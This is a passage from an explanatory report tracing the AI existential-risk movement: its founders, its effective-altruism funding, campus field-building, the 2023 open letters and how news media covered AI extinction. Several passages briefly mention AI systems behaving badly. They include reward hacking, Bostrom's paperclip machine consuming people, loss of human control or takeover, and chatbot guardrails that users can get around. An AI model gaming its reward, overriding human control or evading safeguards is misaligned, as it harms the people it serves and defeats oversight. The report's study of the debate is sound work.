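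Yudkowsky had more effect as a recruiter. He blogged about clear reasoning from 2006, moved his essays to the new website LessWrong in 2009 and started a novel-length Harry Potter fan fiction in 2010. Many readers came for the advice on thinking and then became interested in the argument about AI. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, read the essays around 2009 and has funded work on AI risk ever since.

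Other people in these circles went on to build advanced AI. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, interviewed Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement before turning against it. Torres points out that two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, had long been part of the same circles, and says that Yudkowsky played an important part in starting both DeepMind and OpenAI. So the people who raised the alarm and the people who started the race to build advanced AI were, to a surprising extent, friends who read each other's work.

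*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the research field to Yudkowsky and to Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Bostrom set out the argument in a respectable book, *Superintelligence* (2014). Its best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Without any malice, the machine uses up every resource it can reach, including people. The book became a bestseller, and Elon Musk told his Twitter followers that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

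Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others had just set up the Future of Life Institute. In January 2015 it held a meeting in Puerto Rico, closed to journalists, for AI researchers and people worried about AI. Musk gave it $10 million for research soon afterward, and by that summer it had awarded about $7 million to 37 teams. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities, used the example of a cleaning robot to describe five faults for engineers to work on. One was reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing the job. A student could write a thesis on any of the five without believing that AI would kill anybody, which made the field much easier to join.

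### Effective altruism turns to AI

Effective altruism began at Oxford around 2010, with the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Its early followers took highly paid jobs and gave away much of the income, for example on mosquito nets for countries with malaria. The turn to AI owed a lot to a calculation about people who do not exist yet. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom took 10¹⁶ (ten thousand trillion) as a cautious figure for the number of human lives still to come if humanity survives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save, on average,

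10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or 100 million. At its present toll of about 600,000 deaths a year, malaria would take more than 160 years to kill that many.

Nobody can tell whether a particular grant has slightly reduced the risk that AI will kill everyone, left it unchanged or raised it. In 2017, for example, the movement's largest donor, Open Philanthropy, granted OpenAI $30 million in the hope of making it more careful. Open Philanthropy is the foundation through which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna do most of their giving. OpenAI later released ChatGPT and sped up the race that much of the movement now wants to stop.

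Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority in 2016, the same year the careers charity 80,000 Hours declared existential risk from AI the world's most pressing problem. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* presents this as a trick in which the movement used concern about global poverty to attract people and then moved them on to AI. The charge is weak against Open Philanthropy, because Holden Karnofsky, who ran it, explained the decision in public blog posts at the time. It is stronger against some of the recruiting that followed.

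Karnofsky saw little money or status in working on AI risk in 2016, according to a Washington Post article that the Anchorage Daily News carried in July 2023. Under his plan, the foundation therefore set out to develop young people who would take jobs at the top AI companies and press for change from inside. His wife and brother-in-law later helped found Anthropic, one of those companies.

### The sums

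By the time the Post's article appeared, Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on this talent pipeline. Besides students, the money funded think tanks, YouTube channels, prize competitions, research and scholarships.

Two cryptocurrency fortunes also funded the movement. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum network, gave the Future of Life Institute Shiba Inu coins with a market value of about $665 million. The institute got less than this because nobody can sell that many of the coins at the quoted price. The gift still turned a small charity into one of the richest in the field. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the crypto exchange FTX, launched the Future Fund. By September it had committed about $160 million to AI, pandemic prevention and other causes. It also offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could substantially change its managers'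 estimates of AI risk, in either direction. FTX went bankrupt that November and the fund dissolved. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, lists the other large funders, but its figures are often best guesses. For Coefficient Giving in 2025, the table below uses the foundation's own figure instead of the Bulletin's higher estimate of $400 million.

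| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises other donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss charity | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (Jaan Tallinn's money) | $35 million | $30 million |

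With the smaller funders included, the field received roughly $500 million in 2025 and could receive about $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals include some double-counting because the funders also give to one another. Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from one couple, supplied about 70% of the 2025 total and should supply a little over half of the 2026 total.

Much more money may be coming. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), a hostile account, predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic staff will have well over $100 billion to give away once their companies go public. The amount depends on share prices, and nobody knows how much of it would go to AI safety. But Coefficient Giving is also preparing for a possible large increase in funding, and gives this as one reason for expanding the field now.

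Much of the money in these totals funds research rather than publicity. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Another $70 million or more is for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million is for Epoch AI, which measures AI progress. Donors certainly spend far less on persuading the public, though no published total exists.

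### How a grant becomes influence

The Post's article uses Stanford as an example of this process. In 2018 Paul Edwards, who studies nuclear war and climate change, worked with Steve Luby, a professor of medicine, to develop a class for first-year students on preventing human extinction. Open Philanthropy gave them more than $1.5 million to launch the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative, which supports student research, holds a yearly conference and sponsors a student group.

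In 2022 a student, Gabriel Mukobi, announced a club called Stanford AI Alignment. His plan included a drawing of a tree, with a broad group of students as the soil and the most promising ones rising through the trunk. To protect the club's reputation, he meant to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". When he invited students to the club's seminar, he offered course credit and free bubble tea, and warned of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI went wrong. The invitation did not mention effective altruism, which gives the bait-and-switch charge some force. About 100 students had finished the club's discussion courses by mid-2023.

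Similar clubs had appeared on about 20 American and European campuses in the previous eighteen months. Many of their leaders held a new Open Philanthropy fellowship, worth as much as $80,000 a year to an undergraduate, plus $14,500 for health insurance and up to $100,000 for the group's expenses. The clubs taught machine learning and helped members find jobs. 80,000 Hours advised people to choose problems by how important and tractable they were and how few others worked on them. It also ran a job board, which came to include jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government. Other grants paid for journalism and for fellows in Congress.

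The most detailed academic study of the movement is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP). The researchers examined how the AI safety community sustains itself "through social, intellectual, and organizational practices". They looked at four places where it makes and passes on its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) classes the study as an ethnography, meaning that the researchers observed how people in a group behave and talk instead of running a survey or experiment.

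In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the podcast Overthink, Ahmed described how the study began. In 2022 the team looked at Bankman-Fried's Future Fund to see who did AI safety work and where they came from. Most had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics or physics, though some were philosophers, and they shared a small canon of books. Some recipients were outsiders. Ahmed told Hendrix that computer science professors had used the money to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching and saw it as just another grant.

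In the team's account, community and knowledge reinforce each other. Someone reads *Superintelligence* in a student group, joins a forum, takes a job at an AI company and reads the forum's papers to decide how to do that job. The same people are colleagues, reviewers, friends and sometimes each other's funders. They share ideas quickly and generously, but they can also easily share the same mistake. Edwards noticed that writers on the forums revised their work in response to comments, as in peer review, but without outside experts. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, published by Transformer, which follows the field closely, similarly complains that researchers who built their own intellectual world escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

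Because the team started from a list of grants, it was bound to find money behind most of the people it met and to miss those who reached the same view unpaid. The study can explain how believers became well connected, but it cannot be used to estimate how many people would have believed without the funding. Ahmed found most of her interviewees very earnest, and said that some had joined for the company of people who took the subject seriously.

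Disclosure is a simpler problem. Readers who know who paid for a paper can decide whether to discount it. When Ahmed presented the work at Princeton, a philosopher asked whether the field had anything like the rules for tobacco-funded research. Ahmed replied that she and her colleagues had seen forum users propose leaving out a project's link to effective altruism.

Citations spread influence even without funding. In Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators* (October 2026), the site's founder, Josh Marshall, described looking up a report on AI by the RAND Corporation, a think tank with old ties to the American military. He thought its recommendations were sensible, but by his count the footnotes led overwhelmingly to Bostrom, MacAskill, Yudkowsky, Ord and the institutes around them. If he is right, someone who meets the extinction claim in a RAND report, a university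 course and a newspaper may take these for three independent sources when all three go back to the same few authors.

Ahmed says that the movement also has its own polling organisations, whose numbers reach the press and officials. Only one such poll, by Rethink Priorities in 2023, can be checked against commercial ones. Its figures for fear of extinction were among the lowest that year, so it does not look like propaganda.

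### The charge that donors manufactured the alarm

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising President Trump on AI, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups working on existential risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, chiefly Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, and concluded that the movement was a top-down effort disguised as a popular one.

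Critics on the left object to the same people for different reasons. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to help lead Google's work on AI ethics, wrote a 2024 paper with Torres about what they call the TESCREAL bundle. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. *Whose Safety?* (2026) summarises their argument as being that these overlapping ideologies grew out of a second wave of eugenics and underlie the AI safety movement. Believers expect superintelligence to bring either a paradise of enhanced, immortal beings or the end of everyone, so they think nothing else matters as much. Gebru says they have "hijacked" a conversation that should be about harms AI already causes, such as racist lending algorithms. Sacks, by contrast, complains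 that fear of AI will bring regulation and slow the industry down.

Weiss-Blatt is largely right about the concentration of money. In 2025, about 70% of the field's funding came from Coefficient Giving. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the field was "more fragmented and less sinister" than its critics believe, and pointed to the hundreds of separate organisations on Weiss-Blatt's own map. But separate organisations can still depend on the same funder. This doesn't show that the funder tells them what to say, but it does mean that a researcher who loses its confidence has few other sources of funding.

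The dates give the critics much less support. In YouGov's British polls, the share who counted AI among the likeliest causes of human extinction barely rose in the six years after Open Philanthropy made AI a priority. It then more than doubled by mid-2023, when ChatGPT was out and AI was in the news every day. Bankman-Fried's fund collapsed in the same month that ChatGPT appeared, so the claim spread fastest just after the movement had lost one of its richest backers. In 2022 Ahmed had asked her co-authors why the study would matter if the whole community had dissolved a year later. From 2024 to 2026 Coefficient Giving's AI commitments grew about sixfold, but the share of Americans worried about AI ending the human race was about the same in April 2026 as in late 2023. Grants can take years to have an effect, and most of these were for research, but a billion-dollar publicity campaign should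 have raised that share.

A weaker version of the charge holds up. By the time ChatGPT made people curious about where AI was heading, donors had spent years supporting people who had a worked-out answer, an affiliation with an institute and a probability that reporters could quote. People who worked on bias or copyright had less money and no single story about the future. Ahmed called ChatGPT's release the main thing that happened, but also said that the ideas would not have reached the public as they did without hundreds of millions of dollars. On this account, ChatGPT created the demand for an explanation, and the grants helped determine whose explanation officials and journalists heard first. Ahmed added in 2024 that the campaigners who wanted to stop AI altogether were not particularly well funded.

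Sacks offered one piece of evidence of his own, a survey in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. He attributed the gap to "propaganda money". The figures match a 2024 Ipsos survey in which the share was 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands. Canadians and the Dutch read American news, but the donors aimed hardly any of their campaigning at them. The question was also about AI in general, and as Adelstein said, most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, not the risks these donors pay to publicise. This also weakens Gebru's complaint as it applies to the public, since extinction came last on YouGov's list of AI harms. Her complaint may hold better for legislators, who have limited time.

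### Converts and their money

Donors tend to fund people who already agree with them, so a grantee's belief is poor evidence that the grant produced it. Geoffrey Irving, who now leads Resolution, had worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind long before Coefficient Giving offered him $160 million. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, began warning about extinction in 2023, before Tallinn and Open Philanthropy helped pay for his safety laboratory, LawZero, in 2025.

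Luby and Edwards shared a class and a grant but reached different conclusions. Luby came to find the arguments persuasive and rearranged his lessons to emphasise the dangers of AI. Edwards still thought climate change was the greater threat in 2023, and when asked whether AI could take over enough computers to end humanity, he answered, "Not happening." ChatGPT softened his scepticism a little. Mukobi found the theory hard to believe when he first heard it. He joined Stanford's effective altruism club because he cared about farm animals, and changed his mind as AI improved in 2022. Without the club, he might have drawn a different conclusion from the same progress.

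Geoffrey Hinton's alarm about AI is the hardest to explain by money. He had sold a company to Google in 2013 and hardly needed a grant. He left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely, and he gave technical reasons for his alarm. A Google model could explain why a joke was funny, and digital systems, unlike brains, can pass on what they learn to thousands of copies at once. Donors may have affected how far his warning travelled, and Yudkowsky had already been making the argument for about twenty years, but nobody had to pay Hinton to accept it. His students and colleagues heard the warning from a Turing Award winner who had nothing obvious to gain from it.

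The worry is also older than these donors. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that more capable machines would bring the catastrophe of "the dominance of the machine" nearer. Wiener had no connection with effective altruism, so the idea cannot simply be a product of that movement's money or philosophy. Still, the idea did not spread far for the next half-century, and Gebru and Torres mainly ask why it spread when it did.

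Torres is more persuasive about vocabulary. In the movement's literature, "humanity" can include our species' enhanced or digital descendants, so *Homo sapiens* could disappear without humanity counting as extinct, while a future in which people stayed as they are might count as an existential catastrophe. A voter who hears "existential risk" and thinks of *The Terminator* is not agreeing to any of this. That is a good reason to ask what a particular writer means, but it gives the voter no reason to worry less about being killed. Many people in the field also reject the grander visions of the future or have never heard of them, as Torres says of some contacts at DeepMind.

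Marshall looked into the subject more closely than most outside critics and ended up less sure than Sacks or Gebru. In *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'*, published by Talking Points Memo in September 2026, he called the popular versions of rationalism and longtermism absurd. He also noted that Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic had set off that month's alarm, had spent his formative years among London's rationalists. In *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, published by the same site on 6 October, he puzzled over people who seemed to be everywhere, both among those building AI and among those sounding the alarm. Yet he refused to conclude from this that AI was safe. Two days later he wrote that if these people were not reliable narrators, he did not know who was.

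His difficulty comes partly from how the research was funded. For years almost nobody outside the movement would pay to study whether AI could kill everyone, so most people who know the subject well have worked with the movement's funding or among its members. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told the Post that the foundation had stepped in because others thought the risk too speculative, and compared this with its work on pandemics before the coronavirus. That is a fair defence of the grants, but sceptical outsiders still have few independent experts to consult.

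## The open letters of spring 2023 and the press

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model on the market, on 14 March 2023. In the weeks that followed, people in the White House press room laughed at a question about the risk of human extinction from AI. Eleven weeks after the release, the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement about the same risk. The argument for that risk hardly changed in those weeks, but better-known people began making it, in a form that a newspaper could print in full.

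### The pause letter and the TIME article

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which reached the press on 29 March, called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems. The signatories agreed and wrote, "That point is now."

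Extinction was a small part of the letter. Its best-known passage asked whether we should let machines spread propaganda, automate all the jobs, develop minds that might replace us, or risk losing control of civilisation. Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* objected that none of these was a specific route to extinction, which left readers alarmed with nothing to act on. That is fair, but the vagueness probably helped the letter collect signatures, because people who feared only for jobs could sign it alongside people who feared extinction.

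Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on the first day, including Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple. The total later passed 30,000, but no major laboratory paused. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) calls the signatories experts, but anyone could sign on the institute's website, and the early list included some fake names. The institute also had to clarify in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published on 31 March, that the pause would not stop all AI research or affect products already on sale.

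Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which TIME published on 29 March, he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs. He wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such runs. He also wrote about a child called Nina, who he thought would probably not live to grow up. The article presented the strong form of the claim to a general readership. He expected that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions, "literally everyone on Earth will die", and he called this the obvious outcome.

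The next day Peter Doocy of Fox News raised both documents at a White House briefing (*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). He first asked whether the government would regulate AI, as a thousand of "the world's smartest people" wanted. Then he quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth would die and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" The reporters and Jean-Pierre laughed, and she remarked on his delivery. "It sounds crazy," Doocy said. "But is it?" Jean-Pierre told him five times that the government had a "comprehensive process", and at the end she thanked him for the drama. A reporter who wanted to ask about Evan Gershkovich, an American journalist Russia had just detained, apologised for raising "a little more serious topic".

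Jean-Pierre would not say whether Yudkowsky was right. The extinction claim was then somewhere near the edge of the Overton window, where an official could joke about it but had no prepared answer. Doocy had also altered the claim slightly. Yudkowsky predicted that everyone would die if somebody built a superhumanly smart AI, but Doocy said he predicted this unless AI development stopped indefinitely. Still, the joke was good publicity. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* quoted Yudkowsky's article at length, so people who had never heard of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute could read its founder's main argument in his own words. YouGov began its first poll on the subject four days after the briefing.

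### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton had not signed the pause letter. He told The New York Times, which broke the news of his departure from Google on 1 May, that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had left. He said part of him now regretted his life's work. He had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even further, but he no longer did.

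The headline called Hinton "the Godfather of A.I.", which gave readers a reason to listen. He had helped invent the methods behind ChatGPT, whereas a reporter writing about Yudkowsky had to explain who he was and why readers should believe a man without a degree about computers. In terms of the rival explanations, Hinton's departure is close to a pure elite cue, since most people who heard about it learned that he was frightened but little about why. Much of what he told the newspaper was about nearer dangers, such as fake pictures and lost jobs.

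Many readers took the story to mean that Hinton had broken with Google. He corrected this on Twitter the same day, saying that the company had acted very responsibly.

### Twenty-two words

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco charity with more than a dozen employees, published a one-sentence statement. It placed "the risk of extinction from AI" beside pandemics and nuclear war, and said that reducing it should be "a global priority". Dan Hendrycks had founded the charity after finishing a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley. According to Time's *Dan Hendrycks*, he later became safety adviser to Musk's company xAI. Musk had signed a letter that asked other companies to pause, and launched xAI less than four months later, in July 2023.

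CJR's *Q&A* (2023), an interview in the Columbia Journalism Review, repeats the explanation that Hendrycks gave The New York Times for keeping it so short. The signatories did not agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it, and he did not want to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that would dilute the message. The arithmetic is on his side. Suppose that a list has 30 proposals, and that each potential signatory accepts any one of them with a probability of 95%, independently of the rest. The chance that a given person accepts the whole list is

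0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%.

A long statement would therefore have lost about four-fifths of its signatories, even though nearly everyone agreed with nearly all of it. The pause letter had this problem, because people who shared its worries could still object to the six-month length, the GPT-4 cut-off, or Musk's involvement.

Hendrycks also chose the word "extinction" deliberately. He told Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review, for *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, that "existential risk" would have worked like a Rorschach test, in which different people see different things. He wanted nobody to think the statement was about damage to the economy, so he wrote "extinction", even though many signatories were also worried about other risks.

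The plainer word, "extinction", leaves out futures in which humanity survives but permanently loses control, so the statement is narrower than what many of its signatories feared. But readers understand "extinction" without explanation, and the word fits in a headline. It also avoids Émile Torres's complaint about the movement's vocabulary.

The sentence gives no probability, so it commits its signatories only to the weak form of the claim. Calling for "mitigating" the risk presupposes that the risk exists, and the word "other", before "societal-scale risks", implies that AI already belongs in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. A sceptic who disputes these assumptions has to challenge the wording, and that objection is less quotable than the statement itself.

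Pandemics and nuclear war were effective comparisons for the May 2023 statement. Its readers had recently lived through a pandemic, and governments already had treaties, inspectors and health agencies for these dangers, so readers could infer a policy that the statement didn't name. Leaving out climate change, whatever the reason, helped with an American audience, because climate change divides the parties far more than nuclear war or disease does. The comparison is weaker as evidence of risk, because nuclear weapons and viruses have killed large numbers of people and AI has not, so experts can estimate only the first two risks partly from experience.

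The statement's signatories mattered more than its wording. They included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Heaven also lists a California congressman, Ted Lieu, and a former president of Estonia, Kersti Kaljulaid. Whether the company heads signed out of conviction or self-interest, their names made it hard to dismiss the statement as the work of people who didn't understand the technology. But the signatures were not independent evidence, because Hendrycks's charity approached people it expected to agree, and each new name made it safer for the next person to sign.

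News reports then exaggerated the statement. Michigan Public's *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed* (2023) introduced it as a warning that AI "poses an existential threat to humanity", presenting as fact what the signatories had described as a risk that deserves attention. The Independent's headline was "AI same risk as nuclear wars, experts warn", but the signatories had not claimed that the two risks were the same size. A person could want governments to prioritize both while thinking one was a hundred times more likely than the other.

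Most critics replied individually rather than gathering signatures for a rival statement. Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's deep-learning team, titled his newsletter *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* and asked for a conversation about realistic risks, though he said he really respected some of the signatories. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, tweeted that AI executives were pointing at a monster to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and bias. She wrote that we should take off the mask, as Scooby-Doo does. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, told the journalist Will Douglas Heaven that such talk spreads like ghost stories because being afraid is exciting.

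In a passage highlighted by the technology and security site OODA Loop, Heaven wrote that the Overton window had shifted and that in six months public discussion had gone from chatbots that write funny sea shanties to AI that could cause human extinction. This seems right for officials and scientists. In March the subject drew laughter at the White House, and by June a politician who raised it could point to a list of Turing Award winners.

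### How much of the news was about extinction

Warnings that AI could kill everyone were prominent in the news that spring, but they made up a small share of AI coverage over a longer period. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles on AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to identify and categorize the harms each article described. Of these articles, 16,312 reported some harm, and an article could count in more than one category.

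| Kind of harm | Share of the articles that reported harm |
| --- | --- |
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal, such as breaches of privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as relying on AI too much | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as sexual images of real people | 8.3% |
| Existential, including extinction and loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

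The existential category contains about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of all the articles about AI, but that figure is rough. When the researchers checked GPT-4o against 1,060 harms they had sorted by hand, it had put 15% in a plainly wrong category, and an error rate that high could change a small category a lot. They could also read only about a quarter of the articles they had found, because the rest were behind paywalls. And an average over 34 months hides the peaks in coverage, since ChatGPT did not exist for the first ten months.

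In *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, Roe and Perkins sorted 671 British headlines from January to May 2023 by theme. The largest theme was "impending danger", with 248 headlines (37%). But danger is a much broader category than extinction, and headlines are usually more alarming than their articles.

For *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Horváthová (2025) searched British newspapers from the six months after ChatGPT's release for articles that touched on AI taking over or killing everyone. She found 196 in 33 titles, and the number peaked in May. Most mentioned the subject only in passing. A columnist for The Herald in Scotland, for example, brought up a meeting about an "existential threat" and moved on to disinformation and the Scottish life sciences industry. Horváthová's search ended the day the statement came out,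 so it missed most of the response.

She then analysed five of the articles in detail. They quoted or named powerful men such as Musk, Altman and Hinton, described few ways AI might kill people, and had no women among their sources. Five articles she picked herself cannot show what the British press did as a whole, and Horváthová says openly that she opposes talk of distant AI catastrophes. Women such as Bender and Whittaker did take part in the wider debate, though usually as critics. Her finding about industry voices has better support. Brennen and colleagues, whom she cites, found that in British coverage from 2018, 33% of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities, and 12% of the articles mentioned Musk.

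The press relied on a narrow range of AI experts long before ChatGPT. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), cite research covering 30 years of British and American news in which the ten most-cited AI scholars received 70% of the space given to AI experts. They also cite a finding that a small group of "alpha journalists" wrote a disproportionate share of the articles. When coverage is this concentrated, a change of mind by one or two famous scientists can look like a change across the whole profession.

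North American journalists covered AI slightly less negatively than other subjects, which one would not expect if they had been stirring up a moral panic. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 others published by the same 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East between January 2022 and September 2024. Two language models judged the tone and moral of each article. In North America, AI articles had a 33% chance of being negative, compared with 41% for the others. North American coverage was more negative than coverage elsewhere, both of AI and of other subjects. North American articles were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5 points once the researchers allowed for their generally darker tone.

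Coverage also varied with the outlets' politics. In the 27-country sample, existential risks appeared in 9.1% of the relevant articles from right-wing outlets and 6.8% of those from left-wing ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which examined 7,893 articles from 69 American outlets, gave examples of how their reporting on unsafe AI differed. Right-wing outlets wrote about catastrophe and loss of control over civilisation, while left-wing outlets wrote about systems that didn't work properly, such as a chatbot with "crude guardrails" that anyone could get around. American liberals later became the more worried group, so the outlets' early slant can't explain the partisan gap that pollsters found in September 2026.

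### What happened to the coverage after 2023

AI stayed in the news after the extinction story faded. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) counted articles about AI in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal from 2010 to 2024. Coverage grew from about 2016, first peaked in 2019, fell, and surged in 2023. They also read 208 articles from the year to June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, and found a cautious tone and more interest in everyday uses than in speculation about the future.

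According to *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), articles related to AI risks rose from 0.31% of The Wall Street Journal's output in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, a 25-fold increase that was steepest after 2022. These figures cover AI risks of every kind, including copyright lawsuits, which may matter more to a business newspaper's readers than human extinction.

In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy wrote that people had started using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties and had "just stopped talking about the end of the world". This is an impression, and there is no comparable figure to test it against because the counts by Allaham and colleagues stop in October 2024. But events in autumn 2026 support it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported in September that millions of people had just discovered that AI researchers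 routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. Newspapers around the world had printed such estimates three years earlier, so these people had either missed them or forgotten them.

The media explanation predicts roughly this pattern of heavy coverage for some weeks, followed by a decline. The timing of the polls fits that explanation less well. British coverage peaked in May 2023, a month after YouGov's first polls, yet Americans were no more concerned in November than they had been in April. Hinton and the one-sentence statement seem to have influenced journalists and officials more than they influenced the public.

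### Why newsrooms liked the story

A signed statement is easy to report. The organisers of both letters gave reporters much of what they needed: a date, a text and a list of names. A reporter can write up such a statement in an hour without checking whether its claims are true, because the story is that these people signed it. The harm done by a biased hiring system takes months to document and may involve nobody readers have heard of.

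Each episode also involved a conflict. The pause letter set Musk against OpenAI, which he had helped to found. The press could present Hinton as an opponent of Google, and after 30 May Turing Award winners were contradicting each other in public. Reporters like disputes because they can quote both sides and leave the judgement to the reader. This helps a minority view while it is becoming respectable, because it gets half the space in a story instead of none. It helps sceptics in the same way when most of the famous names are on the other side.

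The Daily Mail's article on the pause letter, one of the five in Horváthová's analysis, shows how sensational the coverage could be. In about 2,000 words, it asked whether we were creating a monster that would "enslave rather than serve us", called Musk and Wozniak "tech world luminaries", and said that killer robots were no longer a science-fiction dystopia but a reality on the battlefield. The claim about killer robots is partly true, but armed drones that follow orders pose a different problem from a superintelligence beyond human control.

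Films give readers images of a danger that otherwise has none. Even the Columbia Journalism Review's interviewer brought up Skynet, the machine network in the *Terminator* films, and asked John Mecklin, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, for his favourite film about the end of the world. Readers understand a reference to *The Terminator* at once, but they may take away the wrong argument, because the film's machines fight a war against humans, while the machine in Nick Bostrom's paperclip example is not hostile to them. Some readers will also conclude that anything that sounds like a film must be fiction.

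Newspapers also compared AI to nuclear weapons, and had done so before Hendrycks did. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023, and found that all three commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or to the effects of climate change. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises their argument that journalists presented AI as inevitable and only its course as uncertain. Magalhães says this served the interests of big technology companies. His complaint applies to frightening stories as much as to enthusiastic ones, since a story about an unstoppable machine leaves little room for people who would refuse to build it. Yudkowsky's article was an exception, because he was demanding that refusal.

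*Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* examined 18,032 articles published by 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024. According to a scholar's notes on the study, journalists sometimes wrote as if AI had a mind, but this was not the dominant way of describing it, and the practice varied more by outlet than by region. Fear of AI also appeared in newspapers before 2023. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites an analysis by Fast and Horvitz of 30 years of New York Times coverage, in which concern about losing control of AI had been growing alongside hopes for its use in healthcare.

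Some editors defend giving extinction more space than its probability seems to deserve. Mecklin had said of his magazine's approach that without attention to existential issues first, "there won't be a civilization" in which other issues can play out. The same reasoning led effective altruists from malaria to AI, and it has the same problem. If a large enough catastrophe always comes first, an editor needs some other way to decide which catastrophes are plausible enough to cover. Mecklin told the CJR interviewer that experts differed greatly on whether superintelligence would ever exist.

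### Who paid, and who said so

Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* complains that reporters rarely mentioned the billionaires behind the groups warning about AI. Horváthová found a similar omission in the five articles she studied, which all named people or institutions with links to effective altruism but never mentioned the movement itself.

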